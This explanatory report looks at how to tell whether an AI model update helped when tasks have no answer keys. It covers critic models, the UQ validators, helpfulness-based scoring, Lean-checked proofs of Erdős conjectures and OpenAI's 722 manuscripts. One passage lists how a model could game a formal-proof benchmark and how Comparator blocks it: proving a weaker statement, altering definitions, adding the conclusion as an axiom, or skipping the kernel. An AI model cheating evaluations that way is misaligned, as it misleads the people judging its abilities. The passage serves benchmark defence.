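If the critic is equally likely to find an error in either version's answers, the old version made about 12/17 of the errors, or at least 21, and the new version made about 9. The update therefore probably gained about 12 correct answers or more.

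The estimate fails if the update made errors harder to find. For example, the old version might make 20 errors, of which the critic refutes 12, and the new version 25, of which the critic refutes only 5. The critic would refute fewer of the new version's answers even though the new version gave 5 fewer correct ones. This could happen in practice, since Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

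The developer should therefore use questions with known answers to measure how often the critic finds each version's errors. This requires enough questions that both versions still get wrong, which may be hard to find for a strong model.

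## Grading answers to unsolved questions

A critic has to point to a specific mistake to fail an answer. The validators in UQ, the collection of unanswered questions mentioned earlier, only have to read a question and an answer, then approve or reject the answer.

### From three million questions to 500

Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. Simple rules removed about 99% of them. To be kept, a question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes to show that people were interested in it.

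GPT-4o then attempted the remaining 33,916 questions, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, assessed each question along with the attempt. A question stayed in only if o4-mini judged that it was clear, was solvable in principle and had an objective answer. o4-mini also had to rate GPT-4o's chance of being right at 40% or less, and an expert's chance of solving the question at 70% or less. This left 7,685 questions, from which people chose 500.

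A question can go unanswered without being unsolved, because someone has answered it elsewhere or because the few people who could answer it have never seen it.

### Approving and rejecting answers

The main validator checks each answer in three stages. First, a model reads the answer, works out what question it seems to address, and compares that with the real question. The model then looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic. Finally, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The model repeats each check three times, and a single rejection fails the answer.

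Nie and colleagues built their validators on the idea that models judge hard answers better than they produce them. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3 gave the right answer about 20% of the time, but it correctly judged whether other models' answers were right 65% of the time. Stronger models did better at both tasks, and judging improved faster than answering.

These two percentages are not really comparable, because most of the answers were wrong and a model can judge wrong answers correctly by rejecting everything. The published figures imply that only 65 of the 500 answers in the main test of the validators were right. Rejecting all 500 would have been correct 87% of the time, while the most accurate validator was correct 85.4% of the time.

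Comparing how often right and wrong answers pass is more useful. The three-stage validator, run with o3, approved about 34% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about three. So o3 could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, even on an exam where it answered few questions correctly. These rates are approximate because the exam's answer key contains errors.

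### What people found when they checked

On the unsolved questions, this validator approved 75 of the 500 answers (15%) from o3-pro, the best model in the original paper. If it had approved wrong answers as often as it did on the surrogate exam, a model that got every question wrong would have had about 57 approvals. But it approved only 6 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it must have rejected that model's wrong answers much more often than it rejected wrong answers on the exam. A developer therefore could not have used the exam's error rates to estimate the number of right answers from a pass rate.

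The validator approved answers to 144 questions. People checked the answers to 91 of these and found a correct one for 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator did not detect. On the exam, by comparison, 31% of approved answers were right.

In a separate check on 25 questions, people agreed with the validator on 92% to 100% of each model's answers. This is weaker evidence for the validator than it seems, because most of the agreement was on rejected answers. For three of the four models, both the validator and the people rejected every answer. For the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator approved three answers and people accepted one.

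The project's website, Stanford University's *About Unsolved Questions*, lets anyone submit or review answers. In June 2026 it listed ten solved questions, the same number the paper reported in August 2025. The table shows eight of the site's nine models and omits K2-Think, which had no approvals.

| Model | Answers the validator approved | Answers people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 0 |
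| o3-pro | 75 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 0 |

From o3 to GPT-5, approved answers doubled from 44 to 88, while confirmed answers fell from one to none. Neither change is good evidence about which model is more capable. The validator approves many wrong answers, and people have checked only some of the approved ones, so GPT-5 may have no confirmed answers because nobody had checked them yet.

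Choosing a different validator could also have changed which model came first. Four of the five models came first under at least one of the six validators mentioned earlier. This was partly because simple validators tended to favour answers from the same model or related ones. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated each other's, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage validator removed most of this bias, but a developer with only unsolved questions could not have confirmed that. The website therefore ranks models only by confirmed answers.

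### Scoring a solution by how much it helps

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, do not ask a model whether a solution looks right. They show the solution to a model, the solver, and test whether it helps with related questions whose answers are known. If the solver makes T attempts at each of n related questions, the solution's score is:

U = correct attempts / (n × T)

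In one example, a hard problem about an algebraic structure named D₈ can be solved by counting certain subsets, called left cells. The correct answer is 11,504. A plausible but wrong solution counts a different kind of object and gets 170. One of the related questions is about the same quantity in another structure, E₇. A solver that follows the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects again.

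The researchers collected 192 problems from university mathematicians, 70 originals and 122 variants. The researchers designed the variants to be easy for anyone who understood the original. Each original came with one solution by an expert and nine by AI models, four correct and five wrong.

The next table compares this method with asking the same model to rate each solution from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs and similar amounts of computing. "Top choice" is how often the highest-scoring solution was correct. "Pairs" is how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

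| Model | Top choice, as judge | Top choice, as solver | Pairs, as judge | Pairs, as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

With only 70 original problems, a gain of nine points for a single model could be due to chance. Both measures improved for all four models, which is more convincing, although the models all worked on the same problems.

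The judges did especially badly with solutions by human experts, which are often short and leave routine steps to the reader. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B rated the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 49% of the problems. The new method did so for 83%. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that this judge rated above average but that scored below average for helpfulness. Of these, 71% skipped necessary steps and 31% relied on a named result without showing that it applied.

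The new method's advantage depends on the difficulty of the related questions. On Daft-Math, a set of contest problems, the judge's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method. The solver could often answer the related questions without help, so good and bad solutions got similar scores. If the related questions are too hard, no solution helps and the scores are again similar.

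### Wrong solutions that help

A solution can have the right method and a wrong final answer. If someone solved the D₈ problem by counting left cells but miscopied the total, the solution would still help with E₇. The grading method would therefore give it a high score. A developer might accept this if the aim is to find out whether the model understands the problem.

A false theory that works for the related questions is more dangerous. Suppose the hard question is whether n² + n + 41 is prime when n is 40. A model answers yes, on the theory that the formula always gives a prime. The result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, but the formula does give a prime for every whole number from 0 to 39. If the related questions are about 20 and 30, a solver using the false theory answers both correctly, and the theory gets a perfect score.

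This mistake is especially likely with open problems. The related questions have known answers because existing methods can solve them, and those methods may not work on the open problem. Son and colleagues have not yet tried their method on open problems.

A low score is weak evidence of a mistake, since correct solutions can also be unhelpful, perhaps because they are too brief or use a trick that works only once. With Qwen3-235B as the solver, only 52% of the correct solutions by AI models scored above average for their problem, compared with 90% when the same model was the judge.

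A developer who uses this method to judge an update should use the same solver for both versions' solutions. If that solver gets 40% of the related questions right after reading the old version's solution and 60% after reading the new version's, the result favours the new version. If each version instead answered the related questions using its own solution, the new one could score higher because it was better at those questions, even if its solution to the hard problem was worthless.

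### A proof in place of an answer key

In mathematics, a developer may not need to judge solutions at all. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures he thought most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in the proof assistant Lean.

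Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the kernel accepts a proof of a conjecture, the conjecture follows from the axioms, even if nobody knew beforehand whether it was true and nobody understands the proof. This makes a formal proof a better substitute for an answer key than a validator's approval or a critic's failure to find a mistake.

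A model could still try to cheat by proving an easier statement that resembles the conjecture, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or using a setting that skips the kernel. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, guards against all of these with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, and the isolated environment in which it runs.

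### Checking that the statement is the right one

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the result would otherwise be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is true with ordinary subtraction but false in Lean, because a = 2 and b = 3 give 3 instead of 2. A model could disprove the Lean version, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though the claim the author meant is true.

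Erdős problem 741, which is not one of the 68, is a similar case. Part of it concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. A tally of results could therefore list the problem as proved, disproved or unsolved, depending on which meaning the writer of the formal statement chose.

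Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, and people have to do it only once for each problem, before any model attempts it. For 50 of the conjectures, the benchmark uses statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

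Formal proofs also take a lot of time and money to write. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof depended on an advanced result missing from Lean's library. A model might therefore find a correct proof but run out of time or money before writing it in Lean.

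Epoch AI has another set of open problems that does not require Lean. Each problem asks for an object, such as a graph, that a program written for that problem can test. These programs are less reliable than Lean. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs might not have recognised correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution that passes the program enters the main count only after a mathematician confirms it.

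### Two conjectures for under $300 each

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all its attempts, including those in the main test, it solved five of the conjectures at least once. It made 172 attempts at 56 others, two to five at each, and solved none.

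| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The score depends on the $300 limit as well as on the models' ability. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the main test, but this cost $405, so Epoch later excluded the result. Astra had been able to exceed the limit because OpenAI had not announced its prices, and Epoch's temporary estimate was about half the real figure. If OpenAI had set Astra's price at half as much, the same proof would have counted and the score would have been three. A developer comparing two versions under a dollar limit could therefore see an improvement that came entirely from a lower price.

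### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. OpenAI had expanded this kind of evaluation because its models were doing too well on existing mathematics benchmarks.

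In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts to check the rest.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

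Mathematicians' verdicts on the rest were mixed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

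The Erdős problems provide the clearest support for the manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29. It says that OpenAI's release solved many of them at once, and links to the Lean proofs and papers. These solutions are much easier to accept than the release's most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. In October, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* described those claims as unconfirmed and reported that an advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

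Even a result with a Lean proof may need more work before mathematicians can use it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that they still have to assess its assumptions and importance. Some readers could not follow the arguments. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

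Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of the best-known claims. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the model labeled it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert review. This is weak evidence against the result, because a model that rejects every surprising claim will usually be right but will also reject real breakthroughs. The UQ validator similarly rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers on the exam.

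The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the model's success rate. One problem can lead to several manuscripts, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on such announcements: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself. If so, a later version could produce more results just by choosing easier questions.

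To learn whether an update helped, OpenAI could give the old and new versions the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computing, and compare only the results that Lean accepts.

### When the count rises and when it stays at zero

If an updated model produces more valid Lean proofs of open conjectures than the old one under the same conditions, that is strong evidence that the update made it more capable at this kind of mathematics. A model cannot produce such a proof by changing its default answer, repeating a mistake in the answer key or writing in a style the grader likes. The updated model may still be worse at other tasks.

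Astra solved two conjectures in the main test and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, but chance could explain the difference. If the models were equally likely to solve each conjecture, and exactly one of them solved each, Astra would solve both a quarter of the time. The extra attempts make chance a less likely explanation. Not counting its main-test successes, Astra solved problem 74 in five of five attempts and problem 126 in three of three, for less than $300 each time. Sol failed its one attempt at each. If the models were equally good at these problems, and each problem had exactly one failed attempt, both failures would be Sol's one time in 24 (1/6 × 1/4).

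A rise in score will gradually become less informative as solutions are published, because later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI can leave out the conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest. By late October, that would have left 51 of the 68 conjectures and removed all five that Astra solved, so Astra would score zero on the rest.

Epoch AI suggests that a later model is presumably weaker at mathematics if it fails to solve a problem that an earlier model solved. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the earlier model solved the problem. Astra solved problem 548 in only one of three attempts, so an equally good model would often fail it. Failing problem 74, which Astra solved every time, would be stronger evidence that the later model is weaker.

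A count that stays at zero is weak evidence of whether an update improved or damaged a model. Both Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, solved none of the 68 conjectures. From that result, a model's average chance of solving one could be anywhere from zero to about 4.3%, at 95% confidence. If an update raised that chance from 0.1% to 1%, the new version would be ten times as likely to solve an open problem, but about half the time it would still solve none of the 68. A damaged version would probably solve none either.
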